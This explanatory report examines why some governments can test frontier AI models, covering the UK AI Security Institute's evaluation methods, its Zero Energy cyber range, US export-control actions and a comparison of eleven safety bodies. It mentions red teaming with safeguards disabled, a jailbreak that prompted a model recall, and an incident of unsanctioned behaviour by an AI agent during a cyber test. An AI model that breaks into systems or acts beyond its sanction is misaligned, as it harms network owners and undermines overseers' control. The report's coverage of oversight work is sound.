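# Why some governments can examine frontier AI and others cannot

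## What it takes to examine a frontier model, and which governments can do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most of what outsiders know about a new model comes from the company that built it. Governments have reasons to want their own assessment. A model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into networks, and many officials and researchers worry about catastrophic risk, meaning very large harm from AI, such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control.

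Most governments cannot find out for themselves what a frontier model can do and how safe it is, so they depend on what developers or other governments tell them. A few have enough of this ability, called scrutiny capacity here, to run serious tests themselves. Since 2023, several states have set up an AI safety institute, which here means any state-backed body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, whatever its official name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, or simply the UK institute), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has published enough about its work to show what such testing requires.

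### The parts of scrutiny capacity

To examine a frontier model, a government needs skilled staff, access to the model, computing and secure facilities, and the authority to examine it. These come from different sources, and a government can have one without the others.

Staff run the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes several kinds of evaluation. Automated question sets need the fewest resources. Agent tasks give the model software tools and a problem that takes many steps. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, and in "uplift" studies, researchers compare people using AI with people using only ordinary tools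 such as internet search. Even automated evaluations need experts to write the grading rubrics and check the automatic graders against human scores. In the institute's pilot scheme, a light automated check took one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and the deepest assessments could take several weeks.

Testing software is easier to get than expertise. The UK institute gives away its testing framework, Inspect, and *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists other governments among the users of the institute's tools. A new institute can download Inspect in an afternoon, but it also needs people who can tell when a model's answer about a pathogen is worrying.

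The most valuable level of access is pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before customers can use it. Testers also learn more if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards switched off, because a refusal shows little about what the model could do if someone bypassed those safeguards. A government with no agreement can still buy the released product. It can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, and test it without the developer's consent. AISI found that on cyber tasks, the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

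So a capable team can study frontier capabilities without any developer's cooperation, but if it relies on open-weight models, it does so roughly half a year late, at least in this one field. By then its findings are somewhat less useful because, as AISI points out, once a model's weights are released, anyone can remove its safeguards, and copies run on private systems that nobody monitors.

The next requirement is computing power and a secure place to use it. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Secure facilities are perhaps harder to get right, because a tester who switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something must be sure that the attack can't reach systems outside the test. AISI is one of the best-equipped government testers in the world, but three years in it was still working on the security of its testing environment, according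 to an update it published on 1 October 2026. It has also issued an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber test.

Authority, the power to demand information or to act on what a test finds, is one form of leverage. Leverage is anything that makes a developer give a government access that it could refuse or delay. A host state, the state whose law governs a developer's headquarters and main operations, starts with more leverage than others. The UK institute has no statutory power to make a company submit a model, and works through agreements instead. Beaumont, its director when the review appeared, wrote that developers keep cooperating because the tests are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk. A director has an interest in saying this, but the agreements have given the institute real access. It had tested more than 30 models under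 them by December 2025.

Britain therefore has people and access but little formal authority. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has more formal authority because it can invoke a statute. A middle power is a state with real resources and influence but no frontier developer under its jurisdiction and no superpower's reach. It may have excellent university laboratories but no early access to models. A ministry could also receive an early copy of a model and have nobody able to test it.

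### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported on two OpenAI models that had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. The case illustrates all four components and the limits of the last.

The preparation began months before. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an AISI cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks) representing a small, weakly defended company network. Later in the spring, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both ranges gave the model initial access to the network and had almost no defences. A test that models pass this often soon stops distinguishing strong models from stronger ones, so AISI built harder ranges in consultation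 with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency.

The hardest of them, Zero Energy, imitates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute worked with SpecterOps, a private security firm, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The testers had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges but did not do so in this one, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness the builders did not know about.

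AISI ran the test on three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale since July; GPT-6 Astra, its much stronger successor; and a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was tested from 10 to 13 November. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that all three ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

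GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost an estimated $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Journalists mostly cited the fastest run in their headlines, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

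Multiplying each median by the number of runs gives a total of about $7,000 in model usage for the two successful models. This is a rough figure, since medians don't give exact totals, but any government could afford it. The greater expense was five months of specialist work beforehand and keeping a team ready to use a four-day window. Twelve runs of that length would not fit end to end into four days, so the institute must also have had several copies of the network running at once.

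It is harder to say how many people this took, because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as a whole. The outside firm and the NCSC's reviewers also contributed. To repeat the exercise, a second government would need engineers who can build a realistic network, security professionals who can harden it, a cyber agency willing to help, and a developer willing to lend an unreleased model with its protections off.

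Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the result's limits outside the institute's own report. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no human defenders watching, so the result doesn't show whether a model would escape notice on a live network. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, and the models had no internet access. The testers also set up the range incorrectly, which let the models reach more of the internal network from the start than the design allowed. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

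That error weakens any claim that the models can break in from outside. It affects the comparison between models much less if all three had the same head start, since GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the limits of a model that succeeds every time remain unknown. This is a minor problem for measurement, as the institute expected the Zero Energy range to last and it was beaten on first use.

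The aftermath of the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows the limits of the state's authority, since its public response was to give advice. On 17 November, four days after the test ended, OpenAI published its own rating of the model's cyber risk as "Critical", the top tier of its scale. The UK institute's report supported that rating two weeks later, when the model was already on sale. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted fuller cyber abilities. The order of events does not prove that the British findings led to the rating or the launch measures. On the day of the institute's report, the NCSC published a warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

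A good result in such a test also does not certify that a system is safe. In its early account of its methods, the institute judged the science too immature for anyone to declare a system "safe" based on an independent evaluation. Testing gives a government a better-informed opinion and some warning of risks.

### Eleven governments in late 2026

The table lists the main body in each of eleven jurisdictions. An entry of "unknown" does not mean zero. Each figure is dated because several are old, and none should be assumed current without a check.

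| Jurisdiction | Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Pre-release access | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | 100+ technical staff (mid-2026) | £66m (mid-2026) | Yes, by agreement (2026) | No statutory power to compel tests (2026) |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unknown | Up to $10m (fiscal 2024) | Yes, by agreement (since 2024) | None of its own to compel tests (2025) |
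| EU | EU AI Office | 125+ across all its work (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Information requests, model evaluations, fines (from August 2026) |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Unknown | Unknown | For the association, unknown; public generative AI services file with the internet regulator before launch (2023 rules) | With the regulator, not the association (2025) |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | National AI law without penalties (2025) |
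| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | With the science ministry, which can investigate and fine (from January 2026) |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Unknown | About C$10m (C$50m over five years, 2024) | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |
| France | INESIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None of its own; the EU AI Act applies (2025) |
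| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown; A$29.9m in total (2025) | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |

We call the American body the US center from here on because its initials, CAISI, are also those of the Canadian institute. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its budget entry is the ceiling Congress set for that institute in fiscal 2024, which may understate the funds available to it now. Canada's entry is an average based on a commitment in the 2024 federal budget.

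The figures in the British row are already changing. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026 that the government would put an additional £120 million into the UK institute, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much that adds to £66 million a year depends on how many years it covers. A government press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), called the institute's testing team the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. This is probably right, but it is the government's description of its own institute, and the many gaps in the staff column make it hard to check.

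Counting institutes hides the gaps between governments. By that count, eleven jurisdictions across every continent represented here have roughly one unit each. But Canada's institute, on the 2024 figure, has less than a tenth of the British institute's annual funding. France's INESIA coordinates the work of existing public bodies and is not a new agency with its own legal standing. The Chinese association also brings together existing institutions, while the power to hold up a product lies with a regulator that would not be counted as a safety institute. The European body with the strongest legal tools is an office of the Commission, so a count of bodies called "institute" would miss it.

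Names also change without the capacity changing. The UK institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the group linking several of these bodies is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A better measure of capacity is whether each government in the table could have run the Zero Energy test in those four days in November. Britain could have, and the United States plausibly could have. For most of the others, the public record is too thin to say, but a confident guess would be no.

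### Seven explanations for the difference

Seven explanations compete to account for this pattern, and several could be true together.

- Governments whose leaders took catastrophic risk seriously, and early, built the capacity to study it.
- Host states get access because the developers live under their law and within reach of their officials.
- A large market backed by legal powers can make developers open up as the price of doing business there.
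- Testing costs money every year, so the states that pay for it have it.
- Pay and hiring rules decide whether a government can recruit people whom the developers also want.
- Security agencies bring secret knowledge, cleared staff and secure buildings, and developers may trust a tester that has them behind it.
- A government can hire only the experts who live nearby or are willing to move, which favours countries with a deep pool of AI researchers.

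## The case for political attention to catastrophic risk

The people who built the UK institute tend to credit political will. In their account, a prime minister came to worry about catastrophic risk early, and the staff, money and access followed. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the institute and its forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, since June 2023. In the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he quoted a complaint from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about the public sector's "lack of will", and answered that the taskforce had "an abundance of will". The following May, in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), he described the institute as part of a strategy "driven by the Prime Minister", Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

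Two of Sunak's staff in the prime minister's office went on to run the organisation. Oliver Ilott, who had led Sunak's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director in its first summer. Henry de Zoete, now the institute's director, was Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* page credits him with leading the strategy that produced both the institute and the summit at Bletchley Park. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, write that world leaders agreed AI might do catastrophic harm and that Britain launched the institute in response. They are good witnesses to what happened, but less reliable on why, since their explanation reflects well on them and on the politician they worked for.

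### Why this worry would lead to testing

Matt Clifford, an investor who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, explained to MPs on 8 November 2023 why concern about catastrophic risk called for government testers (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million, and Clifford expected investment in the models of 2024 to be 10 to 100 times greater. Nobody, including the companies making them, could predict what such models would be able to do.

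Clifford saw two weaknesses in leaving the tests to the developers. Private companies lack the secret knowledge about extreme cyber and biological threats that the most serious tests require. Commercial pressure was also growing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival selling a chatbot, and Clifford doubted that it could take that long again.

Emran Mian, the senior official in charge of digital technology at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explained at the same hearing why other AI problems did not call for a new body. Britain already had regulators for data protection, competition and medicines, and the government had seen no evidence that they lacked the powers they needed, but there was a gap in frontier safety. A leader who worries mainly about privacy can leave AI to the privacy regulator, but one who worries that an unreleased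 model could help someone make a pathogen has nobody to ask except the company that built it. If this is right, concern about catastrophe should lead governments to build the capacity to examine frontier AI, and general enthusiasm for AI policy should do so much less.

### Britain from March to November 2023

In March 2023, the government first announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, as part of an update to its foreign and defence strategy. Public alarm was rising at the time. Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development in an open letter, which International Business Times UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* gave as background to the decision. In April, Hogarth, not yet in government, published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning that a corporate race towards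 "God-like" AI could at worst destroy the human race, as TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) recounts.

On 24 April Sunak and Donelan gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's official statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) adds that, after a polite conversation about the economy, Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks, invited them to a summit in the autumn, and got each of them to agree to give the taskforce pre-release access.

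According to TIME, two people with knowledge of the meeting recalled Sunak asking why the three had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak had advance word of it, or they have confused two events.

Sunak announced the summit in early June, during a visit to the United States, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). On 12 June he announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Six days later the government named Hogarth to chair the taskforce and report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. On 7 September it renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its focus on risks from the most advanced models.

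In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Sunak announced that Britain would establish an AI safety institute. The government published its own analysis of AI risks the same day, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. Sunak quoted the extinction declaration, acknowledged that some experts thought extinction would never happen, and said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when the developers themselves gave such warnings.

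The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* calls Sunak's decision to invite China "a very big call". On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session without China, where nine companies agreed to test their next models for extreme risks before release, working with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. That afternoon the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair.

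### How sponsorship became capacity

The UK government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, then changed what the money was for. According to its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers meant to spend it on foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months. Seven weeks later, Sunak told London Tech Week that the same £100 million made Britain the biggest government funder of AI safety. In September, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament still described the money as helping the country adopt safe AI, and *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the trade association techUK, listed new public-sector uses among the taskforce's jobs. By November, those uses were no longer among the core functions. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*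 (2023) lists three for the new body: evaluating advanced systems, basic safety research and exchanging information.

Mian told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years, or about £50 million a year, and that the government would keep funding at that level until the end of the decade. TIME put the institute's budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart, which started at the same time. A long commitment is easier to obtain when the prime minister wants to announce it at a summit, but later governments would have to honour it, and Sunak lost office in July 2024.

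The prime minister's personal role is easiest to see in the government's direct line to the companies. Clifford told TIME that governments have protocols for talking to one another, but until 2023 they had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sunak invited the heads of three companies to a joint meeting, where they promised access that no law required them to give.

But the promise was vague. TIME reports that after the June speech, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what "early or priority access" meant. The government asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which would have let it examine the models more deeply than by questioning them through a chat window. The companies refused because they feared other governments would want the same. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

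The two sides then reached a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and the testers would enter no classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the testers manage without classified information by asking about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed advice on working with one can do the same for a dangerous virus.

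Sunak's attention led to a promise of access in one meeting, but officials needed much of a year to turn it into tests. In an interview for TIME's September 2023 profile, Hogarth would not say what access the taskforce had, if any. Clifford told MPs in November that the agreements with the three companies were still being negotiated, and that in theory the signatories of the Bletchley testing deal could abandon it the next day. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute announced in a progress report, written after almost eight months of operation, that it had begun testing models before their release.

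Apart from any latitude on hiring and pay, the taskforce seems to have had priority within normal government process more than exemption from it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* says it would have the "agility and delegated authority" of the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines. But Hogarth's first report states that the usual Treasury spending controls applied, that the department's top civil servant was accountable for the money, and that staff had to follow the normal rules on conflicts of interest. Sunak gave up a senior private secretary, Ilott, to run the taskforce, and a chair who reports to the prime minister can presumably speed up a stalled request. Even so, Hogarth wrote in May 2024 of "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome", without saying what they were.

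The government still had to persuade experts to join. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused a PhD to join in April. Donelan had recruited Rajkumar, whom UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes as a leading figure behind the summit. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of collective experience. On 30 October Hogarth (2023) reported that the research team had tripled in size and reached 150 years. Total years of experience can overstate a team's growth, because a single senior professor can add a dozen. Headcount is a firmer measure, and by May 2024 there were more than 30 technical researchers, up from one eleven months earlier.

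The taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join, according to its second progress report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. Companies offered prestige and far more money. Hogarth, who worked unpaid, told TIME that a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service and would take a real pay cut for it.

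Political sponsorship gave researchers reasons to join AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recommends the institute to senior researchers partly for its access to "very senior government decision makers". Another account on AISI's website, in which a recruit explains the decision to join, cites the institute's role at the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul. A researcher who wants to influence what governments do about AI has more reason to join an institute if the prime minister pays attention to its findings than if a junior minister leaves them unread.

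The taskforce also wanted findings ready for the leaders to see at the summit, which Mian described to MPs as "an important test". Its researchers opened the roundtables with demonstrations, including one in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's questions suggested a working-class background. Mian admitted that much of this research had not been peer reviewed, and a week after the summit he still would not call the institute fully operational.

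The taskforce moved quickly partly because it could draw on specialists outside government. Its first partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release; the security firm Trail of Bits; and researchers at the think tank RAND. By the end of October it had 11 partner organisations. Sunak could pay these specialists and bring them together, but the government hadn't trained them, and a prime minister with the same worries in 2018 would have found far fewer of them.

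### Concern about risk or ambition to lead

The taskforce and its £100 million were already a month old by the time of the Downing Street meeting, and the reasons ministers gave for them in April had little to do with catastrophe. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) nevertheless traces the institute to that meeting, where, as Sunak recalls, the pace of development was "surprising even to" the visitors.

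The April press release is mostly about growth. It cites research that widespread adoption of the models could triple national productivity growth, and it promises "sovereign" capabilities and a Britain that is a "science and technology superpower by 2030". It also presents Britain as a global standard bearer for AI safety, and Donelan said that the greatest capability the country could develop was in the safety and reliability of these systems. But the release's argument for safety is that people will not adopt technology they distrust, and it does not mention bioweapons or loss of control.

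Sunak remained ambitious for Britain after the risks of AI became prominent. In June he told technology companies that they should choose Britain for its leadership, and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In October he argued that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

The wish for a post-Brexit role is harder to document. Neither of Sunak's two speeches mentions Brexit, though he could have had that motive without naming it. The Blavatnik School's essay comes closest to documenting it, interpreting the summit as a smaller power's initiative that acted as a "forcing function" on the United States.

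The best evidence that concern about risk mattered is that the plan changed. The plan ministers announced in April would have given Britain model infrastructure and some pilots in public services, and a body set up for that work could not have run a test like Zero Energy. By November the taskforce had become a testing institute. In the months between, the extinction declaration was published, Sunak spoke with the three company heads, and the taskforce got a chair who had just warned of catastrophe in a national newspaper. The government had already committed the money out of ambition, but concern about risk probably determined how it was spent.

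Hogarth's comments to TIME could support a competing explanation for the same change. He said Britain could not compete in building frontier models, since companies were spending $100 million on a single training run, while safety research was "much less capital-intensive". On those figures, the taskforce's whole £100 million budget would have paid for roughly one large model. A government with that budget that wanted only to lead the world at something in AI might have chosen safety testing without fearing catastrophe at all.

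The cheap-niche reading can't be ruled out, and one country in one year is too little evidence to separate motives that pointed the same way. But it doesn't explain the timing well. Training runs were already expensive in April, when ministers chose infrastructure and procurement. By June, the changes were mostly in the warnings and in who took part in the discussions. A fair guess is that Britain needed both motives, and that either alone would have produced something smaller or different.

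### The same worry in Brussels

The EU is a useful comparison because its leaders voiced similar fears that year but responded differently. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen devoted part of her annual address to AI. Clifford told MPs that her language on the risks was very similar to Sunak's, and that she too had called for an international scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change.

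The Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the EU already had a bill that could address the new concern. In November 2023 negotiators were still arguing over whether and how to regulate the most powerful general-purpose models. Britain had no such bill, and it set up its own model testing partly because its government had decided against legislating. Sunak told his October audience that the country would not "rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand, and offered a capability to test models "instead". The MPs questioning Clifford and Mian had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government left it out of its November legislative programme.

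The two resulting bodies differed from the start. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts research and development first among the British institute's functions and regulation first among the EU AI Office's. It dates the EU office to 29 May 2024. By then the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested a frontier model before its release.

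Leaders' concern about catastrophe does not by itself give a government the ability to examine frontier AI. In Britain it did because the prime minister wanted to lead on AI without legislating, so he put money and his own time into testing. The EU focused first on legal authority. Britain's approach was faster, but it left the institute dependent on the companies' goodwill. TIME reports that after the dispute over model weights, British officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered far more than pressing them, because the institute could not do its job without their models.

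## The case for hosting the developers

Britain depends on the companies' goodwill to examine their models, but the American government has other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so American law applies to their headquarters, contracts, staff and exports. On the hosting view, most of the difference between governments exists because only a host state can require a company to let it examine a model.

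Events in 2026 seemed to strongly support the view that hosting the developers matters. In June, an Anthropic model was off the market the same day American officials became worried about it. Britain's response in November, after an OpenAI model took over the UK institute's hardest test network, was to publish advice.

### What jurisdiction supplies

Export control is the strongest tool. The US Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad, and it can impose this requirement through a private letter to a single firm. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used these "is-informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China.

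Procurement is another source of leverage. The federal government is a significant customer for many developers, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out, so refusing a voluntary request could be expensive. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over a contract for classified work. The dispute wasn't about testing, but other developers could see from it how much they might lose by falling out with the government.

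Security law lets officials compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of real attacks and keep the results classified. American officials and courts can also get access to a developer's staff, records and premises without a foreign government's help. These powers make informal requests more effective, because a company is more likely to comply when the official asking can also restrict its exports.

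### Testing by agreement

The US center's routine access still depends on voluntary agreements, much as Britain's does. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and according to MeriTalk it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, sets out the terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

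The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the previous December. The other government counted evaluations rather than models, so the totals don't show which did more, but they do show that a government could get broadly similar access by asking, even if most of the developers were based elsewhere. If hosting the developers gives a government an advantage, it must be in cases where a company would rather refuse access.

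### From a voluntary framework to a recall

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that was meant to make early access routine. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

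A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Public release normally comes after the partner stage, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. An earlier proposal would have allowed 90 days of government access, according to Fenwick. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

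Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about Fable 5, a model on general sale, and Mythos 5, its cybersecurity model. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

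The legal basis was new. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

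Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, seems to have triggered the directive, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. It described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said that other public models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, but the government did not publish its evidence when it acted.

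According to the same statement, both the US government and the UK institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The recall order followed a tip from another company after the model was already on sale, so the recall is hard to count as a success for government scrutiny.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

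A government request was enough to get OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Stratfor quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI still complied, two weeks after seeing what had happened to its main rival. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

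The next step asked less of the developers. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems.
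- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives government testers access to a model, so the accord adds little to what the American government can find out for itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Amodei signed it for Anthropic but called it only "a start". The accord is good evidence that a president can bring the companies together, though Sunak had done that with three of them in 2023.

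### The argument about licensing

The fullest case that Washington now licenses frontier models in practice is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that the recall, the staggered release of GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The recall works as a threat, so later cooperation is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that one president can decide in secret, without a statute or clear criteria.

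According to an anonymous source in a July CNBC report, which ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reposted, developers would need explicit government approval for the partners who get new models early. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

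The denial is accurate about the text of the June order, which does not require anyone to seek permission. It is hard to accept as a description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. The claim about partner lists is weaker because it depends on people CNBC did not name. "Licensing" also makes the arrangement sound more orderly than it was in June. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria and decides before a product goes on sale, but the government recalled Fable after its release and did not disclose its reasons.

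Some of that secrecy has lasted. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. For states that depend on American permission, the second question matters more.

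### What London offices give Britain

Britain is a partial host. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though its parent company, Alphabet, is American. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London. British law applies to all these premises and the people in them, and Parliament could pass a law requiring access, but it has not done so.

DeepMind's London headquarters may not give Britain much leverage. If it did, the institute would probably have noticeably better access to Google's models, yet some of its best-documented tests are of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. This evidence is only suggestive, because published tests are an imperfect guide to access. The government also didn't get the model weights it asked for in 2023, despite having DeepMind in London.

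The offices probably help in more ordinary ways, because executives can get to Downing Street easily and researchers can move into government without moving house. Irving, the institute's chief scientist, used to work at DeepMind. These benefits help Britain recruit and negotiate, but they do not let it compel anyone.

The June recall shows that a developer's London office does little to secure British access when the developer's host state objects. The American order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, so as written it covered British employees in Anthropic's London office and the British government's own testers. Britain's dependence came up again in 2026 with an American request to withhold models from the country. Canada and France host smaller developers, but their governments still have to ask elsewhere for most frontier models.

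### Access without enough people to use it

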